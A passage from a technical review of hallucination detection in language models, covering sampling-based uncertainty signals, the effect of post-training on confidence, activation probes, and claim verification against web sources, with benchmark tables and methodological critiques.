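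That result is weaker evidence against uncertainty signals than it looks, because RAGTruth labels record whether an answer is faithful to the supplied passages, not whether it is true. The comparison of all 22 detectors also used only one model, Llama-3.3-70B.

### What post-training does to the signals

Most of these methods assume that a model's probabilities are spread out when it lacks the answer. This holds quite well for base models. *The Alignment Paradox* compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions, measuring confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Each base model made between 38 and 104 errors with a confidence of at least 0.95. The post-trained versions made 10 to 35 times as many, between 560 and 2,061 each.

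Post-training also adds confident correct answers, so the error rate among confident answers is the more useful figure. Going by the paper's counts, 4% of the base Mistral-7B's answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 were wrong, compared with 25% of the post-trained version's. A confidence cutoff that gave good protection before post-training was therefore much less reliable afterwards.

Some of the change comes from the chat format. When the researchers gave three post-trained models the same bare prompts as the base models, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models, so most of the remaining difference must lie in the weights. *The Alignment Paradox* attributes much of that difference to preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The usual loss function always rewards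 a wider gap between the two, so training keeps widening it even when the model has no knowledge that could justify one answer over the other.

The evidence is more mixed on whether post-training also makes samples more alike. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had base and instruction-tuned models write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured how much features such as location varied. The tuned models' stories varied much less, and in most model families the larger tuned models' stories varied least. But stories have no right answer, so less variety in them doesn't necessarily mean more repeated errors.

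*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with written explanations. Instruction tuning generally made the models more certain of their choices but did not consistently improve calibration. The wording of the explanations became more varied in some models and less varied in others, so varied wording is a poor guide to how sure a model is of its answer.

The most direct evidence comes from *The Alignment Paradox*, which reports that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on post-trained ones. This probably overstates the damage for questions in general. Janiak and colleagues found average scores of 0.76 and 0.71 on post-trained models of about the same size, and Farquhar and colleagues also used chat and instruction-tuned models. The description of the experiment doesn't make clear which questions the 0.51 covers. If it covers mainly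 confident answers, we would expect a score near 0.5, since the samples would nearly always agree.

The measured rate of repeated errors also depends on what counts as a repeat. The 68.4% in *The Alignment Paradox* is a share of confident errors, sampled at temperature 0.7. Tan and colleagues counted repeated meanings at a temperature of 0.5, which makes agreement more likely than the temperature of 1 used in the original test of semantic entropy. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) used a stricter definition, counting only errors that came back word for word in ten responses. For Llama-3-8B on one dataset, these made up about 12% of all its wrong answers. Also counting errors with the same meaning in different words would give a higher share.

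### Newer models and combined signals

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested 13 detectors on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-5.4. The researchers work at the bank BNY, and their tests included financial summaries and handwritten cheques as well as public question sets.

The paper's token signal, TopK, combines the average entropy over the most likely tokens with the variation in confidence across samples. CoCoA, an earlier method, multiplies the uncertainty of one answer by how much that answer differs in meaning from the other samples, so its score is high only when both values are high. The Stacked method trains a classifier on both token and meaning signals. The table gives AUROCs for GPT-5.4 and leaves out a test with only 30 questions.

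| Test | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

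The values in the first column look much lower than the 0.79 from 2024, partly because of repeated errors. When all samples for a question fall into one group, semantic entropy is zero by definition. Among questions with wrong answers, the share for which this happened ranged from 39% on the ambiguous questions to 99% on the financial summaries.

But Pawar and colleagues formed these groups differently from Farquhar and colleagues. They turned each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and grouped two answers together when their embeddings were similar enough. Two summaries that differ only in one figure can easily end up in the same group this way, although neither entails the other. The score in the second column supports this explanation. It uses the same similarities without grouping the answers, and it reaches 0.75 on the summaries and 0.77 on the cheques, where semantic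 entropy is no better than guessing. The samples did differ, but the grouping discarded the differences. So the table is poor evidence about semantic entropy with mutual entailment on GPT-5.4, though it is a fair warning about grouping by embeddings, which takes less computation.

Token signals can help detect errors when all the samples agree. In those cases, the median TopK score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven tests. But between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the test, scored below the typical right answer. The model repeats these errors across samples and gives them high token probabilities, so neither sample agreement nor the TopK score detects them.

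No combination was best in every comparison. Stacked classifiers came first in nearly half of the comparisons across all four models, but methods that need no training labels led or tied for the lead on six of the seven tests with GPT-5.4. Each test had at most 200 questions, and the leading method's confidence interval always overlapped with that of at least one other method.

A larger comparison casts doubt on whether sampling several answers is worthwhile. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on eight question sets, with 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations. Their Calibrated Entropy Score needs only one answer. It ranks the answer's average and highest token entropies against the token entropies of earlier answers, and takes the geometric mean of the two percentile ranks. If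 the average is higher than 80% of the earlier values and the maximum is higher than 95%, the score is √(0.80 × 0.95), or 0.87. Including the maximum helps to catch an answer whose token entropy is low except at the one word that matters.

This score beat SelfCheckGPT in 80% of the combinations and semantic entropy in 72%, but its overall ranking was not significantly different from that of semantic entropy. On GPT-4o-mini, its average AUROC over the eight question sets was 0.68, compared with 0.62 for discrete semantic entropy, 0.59 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.58 for full semantic entropy. On Llama-3-8B, all four averages were between 0.64 and 0.66.

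Villani and colleagues built the reference distribution from the same answers that they scored, which would normally inflate a method's results. The effect should be small here because the better variant uses no labels. Plain perplexity averaged 0.67 on GPT-4o-mini, only 0.01 below the new score, so most of the benefit comes from having token probabilities, not from the statistics applied to them.

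The original experiment had found the opposite, with grouping by meaning working much better than entropy over wordings. The results may differ partly because the tests used different models and labels. Post-training may also explain some of the difference. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that fine-tuning nearly triples how strongly the variety of meaning across samples depends on uncertainty per token. If less of a newer model's token uncertainty concerns wording, then semantic entropy, which was designed to remove the effect of wording, has less of an advantage. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it doesn't fit every model. When Janiak and colleagues included example answers in the prompt, perplexity scored slightly higher than semantic entropy on Llama (0.78 to 0.77) but much lower on Mistral (0.64 to 0.73).

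*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on very small models, of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and found yet another ranking. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer scored highest, at 0.69, followed by agreement among five samples, at 0.64. Semantic entropy gave right answers higher risk scores than wrong ones. The ranking deserves little weight, because the test had only 600 answers, pooled from three subjects whose error rates differed by a factor of 37, and a detector could score well partly by picking up on the subject.

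### Training models to make errors visible

If post-training hides a model's uncertainty, different training might make it visible again. Li, Dai and Li trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on several paraphrases of the correct answer to each question, instead of one answer. A second stage of preference training then rewarded varied sets of answers over repetitive ones. The varied answers all meant the same thing, so this training never taught the models to give factually conflicting answers. The researchers hoped that the models would vary only their wording when they had learned the answer, but would also vary the meaning when they had not.

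Using both stages raised the AUROC of semantic entropy, averaged over three models and three datasets, from 0.71 to 0.76. Ordinary fine-tuning, with a single answer per question, already raised it to 0.74, so about half of the gain did not come from diversity. The combined method beat ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.006 and 0.040. Li and colleagues also found that disagreement grew mainly on questions that the models got wrong, as intended.

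*The Alignment Paradox* instead changes preference training, which it argues causes confident errors. Its version stops rewarding a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers once the gap reaches a ceiling, which is lower when the original model was uncertain. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the ceiling and 2,409 without it, a reduction of 35%. After one pass, the numbers were 1,591 and 1,630, a reduction of 2%. The ceiling therefore mostly prevents harm from training for too long. In a test on Llama-3-8B, sampling ten answers and taking a vote removed only 7% of confident errors while keeping 97% of the right answers.

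Both remedies require access to the weights. Someone who rents a model through an interface has to take its uncertainty as it comes.

### What the signals cost

Perplexity and token entropy require almost no extra computation, because the model has already produced the probabilities. Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured 2 milliseconds of extra time for a classifier that uses only token probabilities. SelfCheckGPT needed ten more runs of the model for every prompt.

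Semantic entropy requires computation to compare answers as well as to sample them. If ten samples all mean the same, the algorithm compares nine pairs, which takes 18 entailment judgements when it checks both directions. If all ten differ, it compares 45 pairs and needs up to 90 judgements. A small NLI model can make each judgement with little computation, but Farquhar and colleagues preferred GPT-3.5. For long text, the computation grows with the number of claims. For a biography with seven claims, about the average in their test, a system that writes two questions per claim needs 42 further answers from the model, three per question, besides the calls that extract the claims and write the questions.

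Some of this work can run in parallel. Li and colleagues generated nine sequences at once instead of calling the model nine times. This takes less time, but the model must still compute every token of every answer.

Yarin Gal, the senior author of the 2024 study, thinks the extra computation is justified. He told the University of Oxford that when reliability matters, computing semantic uncertainty is "a small price to pay". The method had led the rivals that need the least computation by 0.10 in AUROC, but his argument became weaker after the comparison by Villani and colleagues, where one answer's token probabilities did as well or better.

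The choice of method can depend on access rather than price. GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiment, and Pawar and colleagues could get the probability of only one candidate per token from GPT-5.4. When an interface returns only text, the remaining options are to sample more answers or to ask the model how sure it is.

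## Experiments on signals inside the model

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can record its activations as well as its text and token probabilities. They can then train a probe to predict from the activations whether an answer is wrong. Probing requires the model's weights, or activations that its developer shares, so customers of a closed model such as GPT-5.4 cannot do it themselves. The experiments below therefore use open models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

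### How a probe is built

At every layer, a model holds a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 entries. To build a probe, researchers have the model answer many questions and save the hidden state at one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer. They label each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference. Then they fit a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each entry and converts the weighted sum into a probability of error:

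p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the weights and b is a constant. Suppose a hidden state had only two entries, 1.2 and 0.4, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. The sum would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the probability of error would be 0.82. The last step is to test the probe on questions it was not trained on.

A trained probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the hidden state. Most of the effort goes into collecting labels. The classifier that performed worse than semantic entropy in the 2024 test was a probe of this type, trained with few labels.

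### Probes that predict semantic entropy

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a probe without using any correct answers. For each question, they saved the hidden state from one answer, sampled ten more answers at temperature 1, and computed their semantic entropy. They then split the questions into high and low entropy, at the threshold that made the values within each group most alike, and trained the probe to predict the group from the hidden state. The trained probe needs only one answer, or even just the question.

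For short answers from four models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the probes distinguished high entropy from low with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95. Some of the highest scores came from a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions, where a probe can score well by detecting the type of question. A test with added passages is more convincing. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores also fell, although it had been trained without passages.

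When the test questions came from a familiar dataset, these probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on whether answers were right or wrong. On unfamiliar datasets, they beat those probes by 0.02 to 0.11 in AUROC, depending on the model, but did not do as well as drawing the ten samples. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from hidden states than correctness because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the world.

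However, a probe trained to imitate semantic entropy should also inherit its blindness to errors that the model repeats every time.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, by scoring each token of a long answer as the model generates it. They chose entities because an entity has a clear beginning and end in the text, while a claim may be spread over a sentence.

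The experiment used prompts for long, detailed answers about general topics, famous people, court cases and academic references. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The probe takes its input from a layer near the end of the model, and an entity's score is its highest token score. During training, the loss gradually shifts from every token in an entity to the highest-scoring one, because only some of the tokens may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

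The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The last column is for probes with low-rank adapters, small trainable additions to the model's own layers.

| Test | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

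The linear probe's lead was less consistent on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where token entropy beat it on trivia (0.94 to 0.92) and semantic entropy was slightly ahead on mathematics. The adapters came first in every test, but they alter the model's output unless training penalizes such changes. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) instead replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, which leaves the model unchanged, and reports better detection.

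In long factual answers, the best probe detected 72% of invented entities at a threshold that also flagged 10% of supported ones. If one entity in twenty were invented, the probe would correctly flag 36 of every 1,000 entities and wrongly flag 95, a precision of 27%.

The labels also contain errors. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In passages where the researchers had planted mistakes, the labelling process found 81% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The process also counted entities with too little information as invented, so a real but obscure name could be mislabelled. A probe trained on such labels may partly learn to detect obscurity.

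Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop Llama-3.3-70B in the middle of an answer and make it abstain. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA and got fewer than 30% of those right. Abstaining raised this accuracy, but reducing errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider the probes too unreliable for production use.

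Because the method focuses on entities, it does not reliably cover errors in the relations between them. If an answer states that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, the man and the city are both real, and only the relation is false. The labelling process sometimes marked whole phrases to capture such errors.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A successful probe shows that a signal is present in the activations, but not that it affects what the model writes. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in *Do I Know This Entity?* They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a few features from a long list. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, so researchers can strengthen it by adding that direction to the hidden state.

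Researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. Across all four types, some features inside the models were active almost exclusively on known entities and others on unknown ones. One "known" feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and one "unknown" feature to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The "unknown" features were also more often active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

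Changing these features changed whether the model answered. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. The model normally declined to answer a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but strengthening the "known" feature made it invent an answer.

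This is good evidence that the features influence whether the model answers, though the changes were large (about twice the normal size of the hidden state) and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It also suggests that errors can arise when the model recognizes a name but lacks the particular fact. However, Ferrando and colleagues defined the features by familiarity with the entity, not by whether a given answer is true.

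### Truth or recall

Researchers disagree about what probes detect. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) argues that hidden states contain much more information about truthfulness than earlier work recognised. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) traces this information to two sources, one that depends on information flowing from the question to the answer and one contained in the answer itself.

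Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue instead that hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling something it has learned. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. A model that gives Obama's birthplace as Chicago is drawing on a real association, since he lived and worked there, but applying it to the wrong question. (The paper's example of correct recall is that Obama studied in Chicago. That is also wrong, because he taught there.)

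To separate these cases, Cheang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They called the error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors (16% of its errors) and 7,381 unassociated ones.

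The threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Some correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers, so an "unassociated" error may still depend partly on the name.

Associated errors were concentrated among well-known people. Cheang and colleagues sorted the subjects by monthly views of their Wikipedia pages, with these results for Llama:

| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
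|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bin | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest bin | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of all errors in the lowest bin and 29% in the highest, so most errors were unassociated even for the best-known people.

When a model recalls a fact, its early layers add information about the subject to the hidden states of the subject's name. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token, and the upper layers extract the answer. Cheang and colleagues disrupted each step in turn and found that correct answers and associated errors depended on the same steps, which would explain why associated errors look like correct recall. Unassociated errors depended on these steps much less.

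The hidden states followed the same pattern. In the middle layers, the hidden states of the names were about 5% smaller for unassociated errors than for correct answers, but about the same size for associated errors as for correct answers. At the last token, the hidden states for unassociated errors stayed fairly similar to one another because they mostly reflected the wording of the question. By layer 25, their average cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) was about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors. Those last two groups overlapped almost completely.

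Part of this follows from the method, because the researchers identified associated errors by their dependence on attention to the name, as they acknowledge. They treat the tests on the other two steps as independent confirmation, but information about the name can reach the last token only through attention, so disrupting the name itself should have a similar effect. The results on popularity and on the size of the hidden states are better evidence, because the researchers did not use either to sort the errors.

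Cheang and colleagues then trained separate detectors on each type of error, with 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers, and tested them on 200 of each. The table gives AUROCs for Llama. The last row comes from a separate test with five samples per question.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
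| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Popularity alone, measured by page views, detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87 without any access to the model. A probe that scores 0.93 on these errors may therefore be detecting little more than whether a person is obscure. For associated errors, popularity and answer probability were no better than guessing.

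But the best probe reached 0.69 on associated errors, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72. That is too low to rely on but clearly above chance, so the hidden states carry some information about truth beyond whether the model is recalling something. The experiment covers only four relations and two older, fairly small base models.

Training a model to decline questions had the same problem. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions where it had made errors of that type, but only 28% of those where it had made associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, so for associated errors the training was no better than declining at random. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for them to only 33%.

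### Whether probes work on new datasets

A probe trained on one subject should work on others if models encode truth in a general way. If probes instead detect recall, they should transfer between tests of factual memory but do badly on tasks where errors have other causes.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* argues that models encode truthfulness, but it also found the second pattern. Its probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as retrieving facts. On other tasks, they did no better than uncertainty calculated from token probabilities. The paper therefore calls the encoding of truth "skill-specific". The question-only trivia probes described earlier also fit this pattern, since they were nearly useless on school mathematics.

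A probe trained on one test of factual memory may not work on another, either. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained non-linear probes on trivia for three models, then tested them on two datasets they weren't trained on. They scored 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, outperforming conventional probes in five of six comparisons. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) also found that detectors trained in one domain failed to generalize to others, and warned against relying on a single detector for every application.

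*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) provides the strongest evidence for the opposing view. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five types of true and false statements worked well on the other four but failed on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on another type of lie scored only 0.28 on the ordinary statements, usually ranking false statements above true ones. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so there is a direction that separates true from false across these domains. But because this probe had seen every domain in training, its success is weak evidence of how well it would work on a new one.

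The mathematics result from Obeso and colleagues is harder to explain by recall alone. They trained their probes on invented entities and trivia answers, yet the probes scored 0.86 on mathematics problems, where errors rarely come from failing to recall a name. A general signal of uncertainty might explain this, since semantic entropy, which requires no training, scored 0.79 on the same problems. Most of the evidence is consistent with probes detecting a mixture of familiarity and uncertainty, along with a weaker signal of correctness that depends on the task.

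### Comparing probes with other detectors

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in June, compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The datasets cover factual questions, summaries, code, mathematics and software tool calls. Four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters wrote the answers, and GPT-4o-mini labelled them.

On average, access to the model's internals barely improved error detection. For each of the four models, the average AUROCs of text-only, probability-based and activation-based detectors were within 0.05 of one another. However, the best detector for every model was a probe on its activations, with an overall AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The best detector without activations reached 0.69 to 0.73, and semantic entropy reached only 0.58 to 0.62.

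The table shows the best detectors in each setting for Qwen3-14B, the largest model with full results. SAPLMA, MIND and PRISM are small neural networks trained on hidden states. EigenScore measures how much hidden states differ across several samples, while length-normalized entropy and SAR combine the probabilities of several samples.

| Setting | Best with activations | Best without |
|---|---|---|
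| Question answering | MIND, 0.78 | Self-evaluation, 0.74 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | MIND, 0.84 | SAR, 0.75 |
| Summaries | PRISM, 0.67 | Self-evaluation, 0.62 |
| Mathematics | EigenScore, 0.82 | Length-normalized entropy, 0.83 |
| Science problems | MIND, 0.81 | Self-evaluation, 0.71 |
| Code | Semantic entropy probe, 0.69 | Perplexity, 0.68 |
| Tool calls | SAPLMA, 0.88 | Perplexity, 0.80 |
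| Multilingual questions | MIND, 0.75 | Perplexity, 0.74 |

Probes also scored highest on tool calls, science problems and question answering for the other three models. No type of detector consistently scored highest on code, where one of the two test sets had only 33 answers for Llama-3.2-3B. No detector scored above 0.70 on summaries with any model.

The benchmark favours probes because Li and colleagues trained and tested each one on different questions from the same dataset, with labelled answers for training. The results therefore show how well probes work on familiar types of question, and the transfer experiments suggest that they would do worse on other types. According to the description of the code, the benchmark's "semantic entropy probe" also learned from labels marking answers as right or wrong, so its scores don't test the label-free method of Kossen and colleagues.

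Li and colleagues also used the test set to decide whether a high score should mean high or low risk, which makes weak detectors look better than they are. Even a detector that ranked answers backwards would appear to work, and no published AUROC is below 0.50. HaloScope, another detector that uses activations, has exactly the same score for two different Llama models on nine of the 17 datasets, which looks like a copying error.

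The methods differed more in running time than in accuracy. For up to 100 answers from Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity took 4.5 seconds, SAPLMA 4.6 and PRISM 4.8, while MIND took 84. Semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and most other methods that draw five more samples took about 435 to 445 seconds. A semantic entropy probe took 453 seconds because its training requires those samples, but it then scored each answer in less than a millisecond. These times don't include labelling the answers used to train the other probes.

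If a model is closed, a user can run its finished text through an open model and probe the open model instead. When Obeso and colleagues tested probes on text from other models, AUROCs were typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the probed model's own text. All their probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a smaller model lacks the knowledge to recognise some of the true statements.

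*Grounding Probes* (2026) uses the same approach to check whether answers are faithful to supplied documents. Its probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on a new set of questions but transferred less well to dialogue and summaries. The method requires no access to the model that wrote the answer, but a second model must be run over every answer.

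## Experiments on checking claims against outside sources

Sampling and probes depend on information from the model itself. External verification compares the model's claims with documents, databases or web pages, so it can catch an error that the model repeats with full confidence. The verifier is the model or program that decides whether the evidence supports a claim. It needs no access to the model that wrote the text, but it must find the right evidence.

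A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, often within one sentence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence, and in 40% of sentences a reference source supported only some of the pieces. Most systems therefore split an answer into claims, look for evidence on each one and combine the verdicts.

### One biography, step by step

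Take this biography of an invented scientist:

> Marta Hellberg is a Swedish glaciologist. She was born in 1958. In 2004 she led a team of 12, not counting students. She won the Nordvik Prize for her maps of the ice. Her lectures were unforgettable.

Suppose that all of it is true except the year of birth, which should be 1956.

A language model first splits the text into claims. It might turn the third sentence into "She led a team in 2004" and "The team had 12 members". The second claim no longer specifies that the 12 excludes students, so a web page that gives 20 members, including students, would contradict it. Splitting too finely also adds trivial claims, which raise the score without making the text more accurate. For example, *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) shows four overlapping claims that the system SAFE drew from a description of one museum, starting with "Longwood House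 is a place."

The splitter can also change what the text says. Huang (2025) warns in *DecMetrics* that it may replace a wrong birth date with the right one. If a biography gives the wrong birth year for Hellberg and the splitter changes it to the correct year, 1956, the search will confirm the claim and the check will miss the error in the biography. Huang scores splits on completeness (whether the claims together cover the original) and correctness (whether the original implies each claim). A changed date lowers the correctness score.

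Next, the system rewrites each claim to make sense alone, a step known as decontextualization. A search for "She was born in 1958" wouldn't identify the person, so the system replaces "She" with "Marta Hellberg". But if a novelist with the same name was born in 1958, pages about her will seem to support the false claim. Adding "the glaciologist" helps, but a splitter that adds context can also add mistakes. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) found that VeriScore's splitter sometimes inserted information that the source text did not contain.

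The system should then drop "Her lectures were unforgettable" because it is an opinion, which no source can verify. If the system keeps the sentence, it will find no support for it and count it as an error. Filters can also remove claims that a search could have checked, as Song and colleagues found with SAFE's filter.

The next step is to look up each of the four claims with a search engine, often using the claim itself as the query. A search for the claim about the prize may return pages about other prizes or other glaciologists. In the VeriScore study, people judged search results for 320 claims. The top result supported or contradicted the claim 36% of the time, and the tenth result only 13% of the time.

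The verifier then reads the results. It should find that they support the job and the team, contradict the birth year, and neither support nor contradict the prize. Many systems label both of the last two outcomes "unsupported", which treats a missing page as a refutation. Of the 320 claims, the evidence supported 176, contradicted 9, and did neither for the other 135. The evidence therefore did not contradict 94% of the "unsupported" claims.

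Finally, the system combines the verdicts. Two of Hellberg's four claims have support, so the biography gets a precision of 50%, although three of the four are true. Some metrics also penalize short answers. F1@K, which SAFE introduced and VeriScore adopted, combines precision P with a recall R, where S is the number of supported claims and K is the number expected of a full answer:

R = min(S/K, 1) and F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

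With K = 4, Hellberg's biography scores 0.50. With K = 8, the same biography scores 0.33.

These scores were designed to compare models. A reader who wants to find the errors needs the individual verdicts. Here the system flags the birth year and the prize, so it catches the only error but also flags a correct claim.

### From Wikipedia to web search

Min and colleagues started with biographies because most statements in them are specific and Wikipedia covers many people. Human checkers compared model-written biographies of 183 people with English Wikipedia, which cost about $4 per biography. They found support for 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of those by PerplexityAI, which had a search engine.

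The automatic version of FActScore retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each claim is true. Its error rate of less than 2% is the gap between the automatic score and the human score for a whole system, so wrongly accepted claims and wrongly rejected ones cancel out. The figure also uses whichever variant did best on each system. The variant that came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT was 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI. Labelling claims at random would have come within 9 points for the first two. The error rate therefore shows that FActScore can rank models, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular flag is right.

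SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search so that it could check other subjects. It also added a step that rewrites vague references and another that filters out irrelevant claims. This process takes a lot of computation, with up to 13 calls to the language model and the search engine for one claim, according to *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

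VeriScore extracts only claims that can be checked against a source. It defines these as single events or states, with necessary details such as time and place. The splitter receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can resolve pronouns such as "she" immediately, without SAFE's rewriting step. Three raters compared the two systems' claims for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgements.

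Running VeriScore with commercial models on 400 GPT-4o answers cost $1,038, or about $2.60 per answer. That is less than the $4 for human checking, even though the answers were several times longer than the biographies. Song and colleagues also trained small open models to do the same work without the fee, though extracting the claims from 400 answers took four hours on one graphics processor.

VeriScore is still weak at checking claims about how facts are connected. One such claim is that Chuck Norris's karate victories "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A search can confirm the victories and the reputation without confirming that one strengthened the other. Song and colleagues examined 40 unsupported claims from answers to everyday questions and continuations of books, and found no evidence that directly contradicted them. They concluded that it is hard to tell whether such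 claims are false or just can't be verified from search snippets.

### Searching only when in doubt

Later systems are designed to make fewer searches. VeriFastScore (2025) uses one trained model to extract and verify all the claims together. FaStFact (2025) relies on the model's own knowledge where possible and reads whole web pages when it does search.

EAVer uses a model's stated confidence to decide when to search. A small model (Qwen3-8B in the main version) lists the claims, groups those about the same person or thing, and marks its confidence in each as high, medium or low. If it marks every claim in a group as high, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches for the group as a whole and writes a short summary of the results, which it can reuse for later claims. All four claims about Hellberg would form one group, so lower confidence in the prize claim alone would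 trigger a search that might also turn up her birth year. The model learned this procedure from 1,447 worked examples that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with access to the correct labels.

Zheng and colleagues compared EAVer with older systems on FaStFact-Bench, a set of 6,954 claims with human labels. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for supported and unsupported claims. The last column gives the share of unsupported claims that the verifier accepted. The FIRE system keeps searching until it can decide on a claim. The search counts are averages over this benchmark and a second one.

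| System | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without search | 0 | 54.3 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 72.2 | 42% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36% |
| EAVer with Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 74.1 | 36% |

EAVer had the best macro-F1 with the fewest searches, but it still accepted more than a third of unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8 without search beat every older system on macro-F1, although those systems used GPT-4.1 with search results. The choice of verifying model can therefore matter more than access to search. Zheng and colleagues did not test Opus with search.

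The scores cover only claims whose wording roughly matched a claim on the human list. Fewer of FActScore's and FIRE's claims matched, so their results come from a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative part of the data.
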